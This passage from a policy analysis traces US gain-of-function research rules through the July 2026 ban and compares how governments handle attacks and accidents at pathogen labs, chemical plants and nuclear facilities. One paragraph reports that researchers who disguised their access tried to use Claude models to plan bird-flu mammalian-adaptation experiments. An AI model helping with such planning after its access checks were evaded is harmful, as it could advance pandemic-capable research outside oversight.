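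In early 2023 the advisory board that had intervened over the ferret papers concluded that the framework was too narrow. It covered only pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent, so reviewers could miss one that spread very easily but killed a small share of the people it infected. COVID-19 showed how much harm such a virus can do. One estimate puts its American fatality rate at 1.1 percent of cases, far below that of H5N1. The board also objected to blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance, and it wanted one system for both dual-use research and enhanced pathogens.

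### The 2024 policy and the executive order

The Biden administration adopted much of this advice in May 2024, in a policy with two categories of research. Category 1 covered dual-use research, and its list of agents grew from 15 to include every select agent. Category 2 covered research on enhanced pathogens that could spread widely and cause "moderate to severe" disease, a lower threshold than in 2017. Category 2 projects needed review by the institution, the funding agency and the agency's parent department, though the funding agency would still decide which projects went to the department. Federal money could not support either category in seven countries of concern, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*).

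NIH planned to apply the policy from May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, ordering the Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. NIH withdrew its plans two days later, after universities had spent a year preparing for the policy, and it never took full effect.

The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, with potentially significant consequences for society. It called for an immediate end to federal funding of such work in countries of concern and other countries without adequate oversight. It called for similar work in the United States to be suspended until the new policy was ready. It also directed the science office to develop a strategy for research without federal funding, which earlier policies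 had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service.

NIH carried out the suspension badly. In July 2025 it suspended funding for 40 projects. Britschgi reports that many involved bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, and that almost none were in virology. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers molecular biologist and prominent critic of gain-of-function research, accused the NIH staff in charge of virology of defying the order by not reporting their own projects. He said the list should have included dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses. Or the definition may have been too vague for staff to apply consistently. In either case, the people who funded the research were again deciding whether it was dangerous.

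The 120-day deadline passed on September 2, 2025, without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until the agency let him go that August, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason for the delay. He heard arguments about how much the public would see and whether parts of the government could bypass the process on national security grounds. The final policy is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

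### What the July 2026 policy bans

The policy bans federal support for research with a biological agent if the research passes two tests. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that hospitals can't handle or heavy losses to farm trade. The seven outcomes, in simpler words, are:

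1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
2. weakening immunity to the agent or the protection that a vaccine gives;
3. making the agent resist useful drugs or preventive treatments, or helping it evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
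6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

These are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* traces most of them to a 2004 National Academies report written with bioterrorism in mind. A list that experts drew up to identify research useful to attackers has therefore become the test for research that is too dangerous to fund for any reason. The change makes some sense, since a virus that spreads more easily is worse in an accident as well as in an attack. The words "substantial risk" also cover unintended results, which matter more for accidents.

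The rules no longer depend on a list of pathogens and now apply to any microorganism, toxin or similar material that can harm people, animals, plants, supplies or the environment. The ban does not cover a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after review. A project falls into this category if experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of one of the seven outcomes, but not if they would consider the outcome possible but highly unlikely. The rules set no numerical threshold between a substantial risk and a non-trivial likelihood, so much will depend on the reviewers.

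### How the review is supposed to work

Every scientist who applies for federal life sciences money must first decide whether the project falls into either category and confirm the answer in a written attestation. A designated official at the institution certifies that the application is truthful, and the funding agency then checks the attestation. If the project might fall into either category, a committee at the institution, with at least five experts without conflicts of interest, helps the scientist draft an initial analysis of the risks and benefits before the application goes in.

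If the agency wants to fund the work, the scientist and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. These go to a single federal review body that serves every agency and should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. The plan must change the experiments so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. The 2017 panel, by contrast, could endorse creating an enhanced pathogen if it thought the benefits were large enough. Under a footnote in the new policy, reviewers should still weigh possible medical benefits, so a project's value may affect whether they call it dangerous.

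The review body may audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations, in which a scientist says that the rules do not apply. The text sets no minimum. If the body audited a quarter of these attestations every year, a scientist who made one false attestation a year for four years would have about a two in three chance of being audited at least once. At 5 percent a year, the chance would be less than one in five. The higher rate would require a large staff. If agencies received 40,000 negative attestations a year (an invented figure), the body would have to carry out 10,000 audits while also reviewing new projects.

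A scientist whose results unexpectedly look dangerous must stop work immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose current funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life sciences money, and the government may treat one scientist's violation as the institution's. The policy also spells out a legal risk that earlier gain-of-function policies did not. Recipients must accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term from the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that institutions' certifications could expose them to claims under that law, which allows the government to recover three times its losses.

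The text reflects disputes like those Nickels described. The review body must publish its recommendations every year but may withhold information that would compromise national security. Agency heads can request a faster, 30-day review for research that is critical to national security or responds to a declared emergency. Under the text, this research still goes through the same review and is not exempt from the ban.

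### What the policy leaves out

A company that takes no federal money can ignore almost all of these rules. The policy only "strongly" encourages such companies to adopt similar procedures and warns that not doing so may affect their eligibility for later funding. The Congressional Research Service cites a Gryphon Scientific estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Some private firms have federal grants, so the share the policy doesn't cover is probably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

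Universities with federal grants must also look for dangerous gain-of-function research funded by other sponsors and report it to their main federal funder once a year, but they don't have to stop it. According to the policy, ending all such research would require a new statute, and a group of agencies will explore the options for private work.

Purely computational work is also exempt unless it involves an "entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or person that the government will name on a list. A scientist may develop software or use it to design a new biological agent, but a proposal to make the agent would come under the policy. The White House will convene a group to monitor artificial intelligence in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that there is no outright ban on using AI in hazardous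 projects.

Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that researchers who had disguised their access had tried to use its Claude models to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, according to the biodefense newsletter Pandora Report (*Syria’s Chemical Weapons Legacy, US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education*, 2026). Some security experts were alarmed, but the virologist Kristian Andersen thought much of the work resembled ordinary virology. If a federally funded American scientist did the same planning on a computer, the ban would not apply until the scientist proposed to do the experiments.

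### One project under the 2017 and 2026 rules

Suppose a virologist at an American university asks NIH to fund a study of how a bird flu virus adapts to mammals. She thinks the virus might become more transmissible during the work.

| Step | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | NIH staff, after scientific review | The virologist, in writing; the university and NIH then check |
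| University's role under the rule | No special committee | An expert committee analyzes the risks and oversees the plan |
| Federal review | A health department panel | One body for all agencies |
| Main question | Do the benefits justify the risk? | Can changes to the project keep it from becoming dangerous? |
| Final decision | NIH | NIH, after the body's recommendation |
| Check on projects that nobody flags | No random audits | Audits of up to 25 percent of negative attestations |

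Under the 2017 framework, NIH might have decided that the altered virus was unlikely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The project would then have gone ahead without the panel reviewing it. If NIH had referred it, the panel would probably have approved it, judging by its record.

Under the 2026 policy, the virologist has to flag the work herself because it might increase transmissibility. If the reviewers see a substantial risk that it will do so with serious consequences, NIH can't fund the project. If they consider the risk smaller, she may get the money after changing the experiments, and the university's committee will check every year that she is following the plan. The policy makes the process much stricter for honest applicants, but its main effect on dishonest ones is to raise their chance of being caught.

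How the policy treats an experiment can depend more on its funding and partners than on the virus. If a foundation paid for the same work, the university would have to report it but could let it continue. If a company without federal funding did the work in its own laboratory, it would not have to report it under this policy. If part of the federally funded work took place in a country of concern, NIH could not fund that part, however safe it was.

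### Whether the new system exists yet

For now, the virologist's project could not start under either system. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the executive order's suspension stays in place until agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. In early September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the flagged research as paused and listed no new guidance.

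The review body was due by October 18, 2026. Guidance for institutions and the list of entities of concern were due by November 17, though another passage of the policy gives agencies until January 16, 2027, to issue the guidance. In late September, two biosafety specialists, David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz, were still collecting comments on a paper about what the guidance should contain, according to Pandora Report. By early December there was no sign of the review body, the guidance or the list, although agencies may have made progress without announcing it prominently.

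Because of the delay, no one can yet clear suspended projects, so scientists cannot resume even the harmless ones. The delay also allows projects that NIH staff failed to flag in 2025 to continue, because the random audits have not begun.

### Supporters and critics of the policy

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit federal ban on dangerous gain-of-function research and emphasizes its independent review and restrictions on work abroad. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomes the decision to judge uncertain cases individually rather than from a list, and the requirement that lead scientists assess their own work. That requirement helps only if scientists recognize the danger and admit it, so the size of the audits matters.

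Microbiologists object mainly to the breadth of the definition. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Statement on USG High-Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) supports strong oversight but warns that shutting down such broadly defined research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. More than a dozen organizations had signed an earlier letter about the executive order, reproduced in the society's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy*. Infection Control Today reports that scientists also worry that researchers will avoid permitted work for fear of breaking the rules. Vaccine research is one example, because scientists often need to know which mutations would let a virus escape a vaccine, and the policy's list of outcomes includes "disrupting" immunity. However, the policy says it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical countermeasures.

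The 40 suspensions of 2025 give the critics some evidence, because a broad definition covered bacterial and fungal studies that even opponents of gain-of-function research considered low-risk. The episode also supports the case for outside review, since NIH staff missed, or did not report, much of the virology that the order was meant to stop.

Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that he would rather invest in safe facilities and training than ban research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Better facilities lower the chance of a laboratory infection, while a ban stops the experiment altogether. If Fouchier's estimate of the risk is right, a ban prevents almost no expected deaths and gives up whatever researchers would have learned. If the estimates by Lipsitch and Inglesby are closer, even a tenfold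 improvement in safety would leave at least 170 expected deaths a year from a single laboratory doing the most dangerous work, and the benefits would have to be large to justify that. Segal's proposal makes more sense for the many less dangerous projects that the definition might also cover.

The Congressional Research Service warns that a ban might also push researchers to countries with looser rules or to private companies beyond federal oversight. This is a serious concern with a policy that works through grants, and nobody yet knows how many would leave.

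### The Risky Research Review Act

The federal "independent third-party review body" is less independent than its name suggests. The agencies that fund the research set it up, its members include government officials as well as outside experts, and it can only make recommendations. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill from Senator Rand Paul, would instead create a separate board in the executive branch to vote on federal funding for high-risk life sciences research. Agencies could not fund projects the board rejected.

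A Senate committee approved the bill in the previous Congress, but it did not become law. Paul reintroduced it in 2025 as S. 854, and the House has a similar bill, H.R. 1864. Congress does not appear to have enacted either, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first. A harsher Senate bill, S. 738, would cut off all federal research grants to any university or research institute that conducts dangerous gain-of-function research, whoever pays for the experiments. Neither approach would cover a company that seeks no federal funding.

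### Does the ban refute the preference claim?

The domestic ban is strong evidence that the United States does not overlook accidents in research it funds. The government stopped paying for research that its agencies had supported for years, partly because it feared accidents. At the signing of the 2025 order, Bhattacharya warned that such research "might leak out by accident even and cause a pandemic", as Britschgi reports. The U.S. government lists the prevention of biosafety incidents among the policy's aims. The ban also covers scientists in federal laboratories.

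In September 2025 Ebright feared that the administration would restrict research only in China and other countries of concern. He said this could be a "tragic error" because the same experiments would be just as dangerous in the United States. The final policy also applies in the United States, which suggests that the government was not concerned only about its rivals.

But the policy is much stricter when a rival is involved. It bars federal funding for all life sciences research in countries of concern, even on harmless organisms, whereas an American laboratory can still get money for potentially dangerous work after a review. The 2024 policy had barred only the two riskier categories in those countries. Under the rule on computational work, an American laboratory may run a program to design an agent, but the same program is banned if an entity of concern takes part. NIH had drawn a similar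 line in June 2025, when it told grant holders that it would terminate dangerous projects that were in countries of concern or lacked adequate oversight, and suspend other dangerous projects, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

Differences in oversight partly explain the blanket ban on funding this research in China. American officials cannot easily inspect a laboratory there, and a bad experience with one Chinese laboratory, whatever caused the pandemic, would make any funder cautious. But the policy has a separate rule for countries with weak oversight, under which officials assess the risk of each project that could pose a threat. If oversight were the only concern, they could apply that rule to China. The ban must therefore serve other purposes, most likely keeping American money and knowledge away from rivals.

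That motive is different from a preference for fighting attacks over preventing accidents, because a leak from a Chinese laboratory would still be an accident. The foreign rules show that the United States is stricter about accidents in a rival's laboratories than in its own. This fits the part of the preference claim about research that a state favors, but it doesn't show that officials consider accidents unimportant.

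Suspicion of China may also have made the domestic ban politically possible. Bhattacharya and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., both blamed the pandemic on gain-of-function research in Wuhan before they helped carry out the order. It's hard to know whether a ban would have followed if suspicion had fallen on a laboratory in Maryland. The closest comparison is 2014, when accidents in American laboratories led to a weaker response, a pause followed by a framework under which almost every project that reached the panel went ahead.

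What happens to the virology projects that NIH left off its list in 2025 will also affect how strongly the ban counts against the preference claim. If the new body classifies most of them as "potential" and lets them continue with small changes, the 2026 policy will work much like the 2017 framework, but with more paperwork. If it stops the most dangerous of them, the government will have enforced a safety rule even against research it had wanted to fund.

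## Whether other states and technologies show the same preference, and why

The American record on pathogens is mixed and covers only one country and one kind of research. Canada and Britain study the same organisms under different laws. Chemical plants, nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons also endanger the public through both attacks and accidents, but they differ in who owns them and how much outsiders learn when something goes wrong.

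### Pathogen laboratories in Britain and Canada

Accidents shaped British law on dangerous pathogens. In 1973 a laboratory assistant in London caught smallpox at work and infected two people visiting the patient in the next hospital bed, both of whom died. The government set up an advisory group to inspect laboratories but gave it no legal powers. In 1978 smallpox killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at Birmingham's medical school. After that outbreak the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, began overseeing laboratories, as GAO recounts in its 2017 review of the Select Agent Program. HSE prosecuted the university over Parker's infection, but the court acquitted it.

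A British laboratory must now notify HSE at least 20 working days before it first works with organisms in any of the three higher hazard groups. The riskiest work with genetically modified organisms needs HSE's consent. Katsnelson reports in *Centralize biolab oversight* that new high-containment laboratories also need approval or a license from a central body. These duties apply regardless of who pays for the research. In July 2017 Britain had 434 registered high-containment laboratories, while the United States had no complete count.

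The 2007 foot-and-mouth leak at Pirbright drew attention to a conflict of interest. The agriculture ministry licensed the site and was also a major customer of the institute there. A government review recommended moving licensing to the Health and Safety Executive, which runs none of the laboratories it inspects and now oversees the safety of animal pathogens as well as human ones.

Britain also legislated against deliberate attack in December 2001. The law requires anyone who holds certain pathogens to notify the Home Office and lets the police demand better security. A counterterrorism office handles this work separately from HSE. The accident rules are older than the attack rules and cover more organisms, the reverse of the American order.

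Canada passed its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act in 2009 and brought it fully into force in December 2015. Anyone who works with a pathogen at least as dangerous as *Salmonella* generally needs a federal license and must take all reasonable precautions to protect the public. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, applicants must assess the risks of their research, including those from any engineered pathogens, and plan how to control those risks from design through publication. Stricter rules apply to a list of especially dangerous agents, and staff who handle the agents most useful to an attacker need a security clearance. GAO attributes the emphasis on safety in both Canada and Britain to past safety incidents.

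An American company that studies a hantavirus with its own money doesn't need a license or have to notify the government. In Canada it would need a license, and in Britain it would have to notify the Health and Safety Executive. All three governments had reason to fear terrorists after 2001, so that fear can't explain why only the United States imposes neither requirement.

The foreign systems also show some favoritism toward the state. The Public Health Agency of Canada issues the licenses and also runs the national microbiology laboratory in Winnipeg. Its officials told GAO that they try to hold the health minister's laboratories to the same rules as everyone else's. Switzerland had a similar problem and permanently moved inspection of one such laboratory to another jurisdiction. In Britain, HSE can only censure government bodies publicly, not prosecute them, much as OSHA can't fine federal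 employers in the United States.

### Chemical plants

American chemical plants are the clearest case of a state keeping its rules on preventing accidents while letting its rules on preventing attacks lapse. The Department of Homeland Security estimated in 2023 that about 45,000 facilities made, used or stored hazardous chemicals. More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a facility that uses high-risk chemicals, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* of September 2026.

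The accident rules followed a gas leak in December 1984 at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The following summer, a leak at the company's West Virginia plant sent more than a hundred people to hospital. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require federal rules against chemical accidents. OSHA issued its rule in 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a deadline of November 1993 but didn't publish its main rule until June 1996.

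Under the EPA rule, a plant with more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must estimate the effects of its worst possible release, review its past accidents, run a prevention program and plan for emergencies with local responders. It must also send the government a summary. A plant has few other duties if it has had no recent serious release and no school, hospital or other public place is within reach of its worst-case release. The rule imposes the most duties on the most hazardous processes. About 12,000 facilities fall under the program (Minovi 2026, *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*).

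Successive administrations have tightened and loosened these rules. In 2013 an explosion at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people, and President Obama ordered a review that led to stricter rules in January 2017. The Trump administration removed most of the new accident prevention requirements in 2019, the Biden administration restored and extended many of them in 2024, and in February 2026 the EPA proposed to drop much of the 2024 rule. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) puts the savings at about $235 million to $240 million a year, of which about $169 million comes from no longer requiring plants to implement safer technology. The administrations have disagreed about these additions, while the basic duties of 1996 have stayed in place through five changes of party in the White House.

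The rules to prevent attacks came later and had an expiry date. Congress authorized them in October 2006, five years after the September 11 attacks, and they began in 2007 as the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, eventually ran the program. It designated about 3,200 facilities as high-risk, and each had to meet 18 security standards on matters such as fences, access and cybersecurity. Facilities also had to check staff and unescorted visitors against the terrorist watchlist. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years.

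In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew the program for two years, and the industry wanted it to continue. Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage before the Senate's recess, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023), and the legal authority expired on July 28. Paul let this counterterrorism program lapse, but as a sponsor of the Risky Research Review Act he is among the strongest supporters of control over research accidents. In June 2024 an attempt to revive the program through that year's defense bill failed when the House Rules Committee kept the amendment off the floor, HSToday reported.

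The program had still not returned in September 2026. High-risk plants now decide for themselves what security they need, and they can't check anyone against the watchlist, because only the government has it. CISA's staff for chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 a year later. GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary vetting, and Homeland Security refused, citing the lack of a legal framework.

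It is hard to tell how much protection the country lost. CISA has not assessed the effects, and its old inspection data are no longer reliable enough to use. The vetting program was checking about 500,000 people when it ended and had found 13 on the watchlist since it began. It cost the government about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 for each match. A match doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack, but stopping a single attack would have saved far more than the program cost.

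A government with a general preference for fighting enemies over preventing accidents would not have let this happen. The chemical rules do favor defense against attack in one respect, though. Ammonium nitrate, the fertilizer that exploded in West, Texas, was on the anti-terrorism program's list because bomb makers steal it. The EPA has never put it on its accident program's list, so only some older OSHA storage rules address the risk of an accidental explosion. In 1999 Congress also limited what neighbors can learn by restricting public access to the plants' worst-case scenarios, partly because terrorists might use them to choose targets.

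### Civil nuclear power

At first, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave it both jobs and opened the industry to private companies. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for accidents because insurers would not cover the full risk. In 1965 the commission's experts updated a study of a worst-case reactor accident and calculated that it might kill 45,000 people. The commission did not release the update until 1973.

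Congress split the agency in 1974 in response to growing criticism that regulating the industry conflicted with promoting it, according to a Senate committee report cited in GAO's 2017 review. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over only the regulation. Companies need an NRC license to build or run a power reactor, and control room operators need licenses too. Plants must report serious events within hours, and every plant has resident NRC inspectors. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which is not known to have killed anyone, the NRC also required emergency plans for everyone within about ten miles.

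Nuclear plants must also defend against attack, by keeping armed guards and holding mock assaults every three years. But a 1967 rule exempts them from designing against an attack by an enemy state, on the grounds that national defense is the government's job. Regulators have therefore required far more engineering against equipment failure than against military attack.

The government's own reactors have been regulated differently. The NRC does not license most Department of Energy facilities, including those that make nuclear weapons, and the department largely oversees itself. GAO concluded in 2008 that the department needed to strengthen its independent oversight of these facilities. The only fatal reactor accident in American history killed three men in 1961 at an experimental Army reactor in Idaho, which was outside the civil licensing system.

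The Soviet Union built civil reactors without a strong independent regulator. In 1983, tests in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods of one common reactor type could briefly increase its power. The designers didn't change the rods, and when a reactor of this type exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, its operating instructions still contained no warning of the danger. So strict accident regulation depended on who owned the reactors and whether anyone outside the owning ministry could force a change, rather than following automatically from the technology.

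The United States may also be starting to regulate nuclear power less strictly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The administration wants to expand the nuclear industry and meant the order to speed it up.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons exist to deter or defeat an enemy, and states kept them ready mainly because the enemy was ready too. From the late 1950s to 1968, American bombers flew with live bombs so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. These flights made accidents more likely.

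In January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps toward detonation as it fell. An engineer at a government weapons laboratory concluded in a 1969 memo, made public in 2013, that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium, and after the Greenland crash the Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on routine alert.

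Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) uses internal military records to examine why no nuclear weapon went off by accident. He compares two theories. In the first, organizations can run dangerous technology almost without failure if leaders put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. In the second, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave no time to recover. Sagan expected the evidence to support the first theory because the safety record looked so good from outside, but he found many near misses that the public had never heard of.

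During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm wired to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong bell rang, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. Two days later, radar operators mistakenly reported a missile launched from Cuba toward Florida, because someone had run a test tape while a satellite appeared over the horizon.

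In the first of these incidents, a precaution against saboteurs nearly caused an accident. Sagan makes the same point about the crash in Greenland. The bomber's crew had been monitoring an early warning radar at the Thule air base. If the plane had hit the radar, or if one of its bombs had exploded, commanders in the United States would have lost contact with the base and might have taken this for a Soviet attack. He argues that backups can create new dangers, and that commanders who feared blame hid near misses or attributed them to individual error. Secrecy then kept other units from learning the lesson.

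His evidence is limited because no accidental nuclear explosion occurred. Supporters of the first theory can reply that the backups worked, since a near miss can mean either that disaster was narrowly avoided or that the safety margin was adequate. Nobody knows, for example, how close the Volk Field pilots came to firing anything.

The state did spend heavily on safer weapons. From 1955 engineers tested bombs to make sure they would not produce a nuclear explosion if their conventional explosive went off at a single point, as it might in a fire or crash. In 1968 the Defense Department required the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to be below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident. To meet these limits, engineers designed switches that only a unique signal could close and linked them to parts that fail early in a fire,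 disabling the bomb.

Locks against deliberate misuse arrived sooner than switches against accidents. Members of Congress who visited European bases in late 1960 worried that allied soldiers, or anyone who overpowered a sentry, could use American weapons. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe. The first bomb with the full set of accident switches entered service in 1977, 16 years after Goldsboro, and some older bombs stayed on alert bombers until about 1990. The faster response to misuse fits the claimed preference, although the locks were simpler to add than a redesigned electrical system. The Air Force also resisted locks on its own missiles because they might delay a launch, so it seems to have disliked any device that made a weapon less ready, whether the device guarded against misuse or accidents.

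### Five explanations and what each predicts

These cases help to choose among five explanations for why a government might do more about attacks than about accidents.

1. **Adaptation.** Attackers change their plans when defenses improve, so a rational state spends extra to stay ahead of them. If this is right, defense against attack should stay strong even in quiet years, and the state should have no reason to go easy on its own laboratories.
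2. **Shock.** Laws follow visible disasters. Attack laws should then follow attacks and accident laws should follow accidents, and both should weaken as memories fade.
3. **Self-oversight.** An agency that promotes a technology judges its safety leniently. Accident rules should be weak where one body does both jobs and should get stricter once somebody separates them.
4. **Money.** Defense programs pay researchers and companies, while safety rules cost them time and money, so they lobby for the first and against the second. Rules should match what the best-organized operators want.
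5. **Blame.** Governments conceal or play down accidents that would embarrass them, though they gain by publicizing an enemy's attack. Accident rules should be weakest where the state runs the work in secret.

Adaptation alone would make unequal treatment sensible. Suppose ten similar plants each have a 1 percent chance of a serious accident every year. Making five of them perfectly safe halves the expected number of accidents. But if a terrorist intends to attack one of the ten, guarding five may achieve nothing, because he can choose one of the others. Most of the benefit would then come from guarding the last plant. Adaptation can therefore justify a large budget, but only if the defenses cover nearly every target or stop attackers before they choose one.

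Much American biodefense fails this test. Only about 2 percent of the money went to preventing attacks, and an anthrax vaccine is useless if the attacker switches to another agent. Disease surveillance and drugs that work against many pathogens do better because the attacker can't easily avoid them.

Psychology gives another reason to doubt that adaptation explains officials' choices. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske found that people estimated the damage from a harmful act as greater when they believed it was intentional, though all participants saw the same damage figures. The harm in these experiments was already done, so no enemy could adapt to make it worse. If officials and voters think this way, an attack will shock them more than an accident of the same size. The anthrax letters killed five people, and the main law followed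 about eight months later. An explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers in October 1989, and OSHA's rule took 28 months. The comparison is rough, since the letters also raised fears of a far larger attack. Intent also isn't the only thing that shocks people, since Three Mile Island led quickly to new rules with no enemy and no known deaths.

### How the explanations fare

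The table scores each explanation by how well its prediction matches the laws and events in each case. "Yes" means a good match, "partly" means some of the evidence matches, and "no" means the evidence contradicts the prediction.

| Explanation | Canada and UK laboratories | US chemical plants | Civil nuclear power | US nuclear weapons | US laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
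| Shock | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Self-oversight | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Money | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Blame | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The scores are judgments, and adding them up would mean little because several explanations predict the same thing in some cases. For example, chemical plants are private and their explosions are hard to hide, so self-oversight and blame both predict the strict accident rules that exist. We can't use this case to tell the two explanations apart. The useful evidence comes from cases where two explanations make different predictions.

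The adaptation and shock explanations make different predictions about chemical plants. Terrorists were at least as able to change their plans in 2023 as in 2007, so the adaptation explanation predicts that Congress would have kept the security standards. Congress instead let them expire after 16 years in which no terrorist attack on an American plant had shocked the public, roughly as the shock explanation predicts. One senator's objection started the lapse, so chance may have played a part. But the House had voted almost unanimously for renewal, and Congress still hadn't found a way around him three years later. It would probably have found one within weeks of an attack.

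Adaptation explains more in the case of nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union was adjusting its forces to American ones. A bomber on the ground was safer for people nearby but easier for an enemy to destroy, so some of the risk at Goldsboro came from maintaining deterrence. But adaptation can't explain why the government kept the engineer's findings secret until 2013, long after the Soviet Union could have gained anything from them.

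Adaptation explains why the strictest rules for American laboratories cover the agents an attacker would want, but not why the 1918 influenza virus is outside Tier 1, since an attacker who wanted to cause a pandemic might choose it too.

Shock can explain the rules on pathogens in all three countries. Britain's rules followed the escapes of smallpox in 1978 and foot-and-mouth in 2007, while the American registration law followed the anthrax letters. If the letters had arrived in London and the smallpox had escaped in Maryland, each country might well have adopted the other's system. A small accident may not be enough, since the two deaths in Britain in 1973 led only to an advisory group. Shock explains less about nuclear power, because the law required reactor licenses before any civil reactor had failed. However, people had already seen Hiroshima and may not have needed an accident to be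 afraid.

An accident also has to become public before it can shock people. Goldsboro might have transformed nuclear safety in 1961 if Americans had known how close the bomb came to exploding. The United States could not hide the crashes in Spain and Greenland from foreign governments, and the Greenland crash ended the flights. Blame thus helps explain why some accidents do not lead to reform. When the Soviet Union hid the cause of the deaths at Sverdlovsk, it also removed the pressure for change that such an accident would normally create.

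The best evidence for self-oversight as an explanation comes from comparing the private and government halves of the American nuclear industry, which used similar physics and drew on the same pool of engineers. Congress gave the private half an independent regulator in 1974 but left the Department of Energy largely in charge of overseeing its own plants. The government's weapons plants were also much more secret, however, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the lack of an independent regulator and how much from the lack of public scrutiny.

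Canada is the main counterexample to the self-oversight explanation. The same agency licenses laboratories and runs one of the most important ones, yet the country has some of the most comprehensive rules anywhere. A general law that binds everyone may limit the harm from self-oversight, because the agency would have to break its own published rules to favor itself. The American system leaves more to discretion. GAO found that only one of the ten registrations the Select Agent Program had suspended or revoked by 2016 belonged to a federal laboratory. The program referred various laboratories to the health department's inspector general for failing to properly kill the pathogens in samples, but it did not refer the department's own laboratories after two such incidents in 2014.

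No federal laboratory had ever paid a fine under the program, whereas Texas A&M University paid $1 million after failing to report accidents. The health department's inspector general explained that fining a federal laboratory would bring the government no money and that corrective plans work better. Both points are reasonable, but they would also justify not fining many state universities, including Texas A&M, because their fines come out of public funds.

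The self-oversight explanation also fits private laboratories in the United States poorly. It predicts that the government will be strict with outsiders and lenient with itself, but companies that take no federal money have the fewest duties of all. The American habit of regulating research through grants explains this better than any of the five explanations.

Financial interest explains what operators ask for better than it explains what they get. The chemical industry wanted to keep a security program that gave it free access to government intelligence, but lost it. Accident rules that cost plants far more have survived in their basic form. Nuclear utilities were rich and well connected but still ended up with some of the strictest safety rules of any industry. Scientists do object to controls. The virologist Peter Palese told Katsnelson in 2009 that existing restrictions were driving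 good scientists away and that more oversight would stop neither accidents nor a determined villain. He was complaining about security rules as much as safety rules, which fits poorly with the idea that researchers welcome defense policy and resist only safety. Researchers welcomed the defense grants but objected to both kinds of rules on working with pathogens.

### The form of the claim that survives

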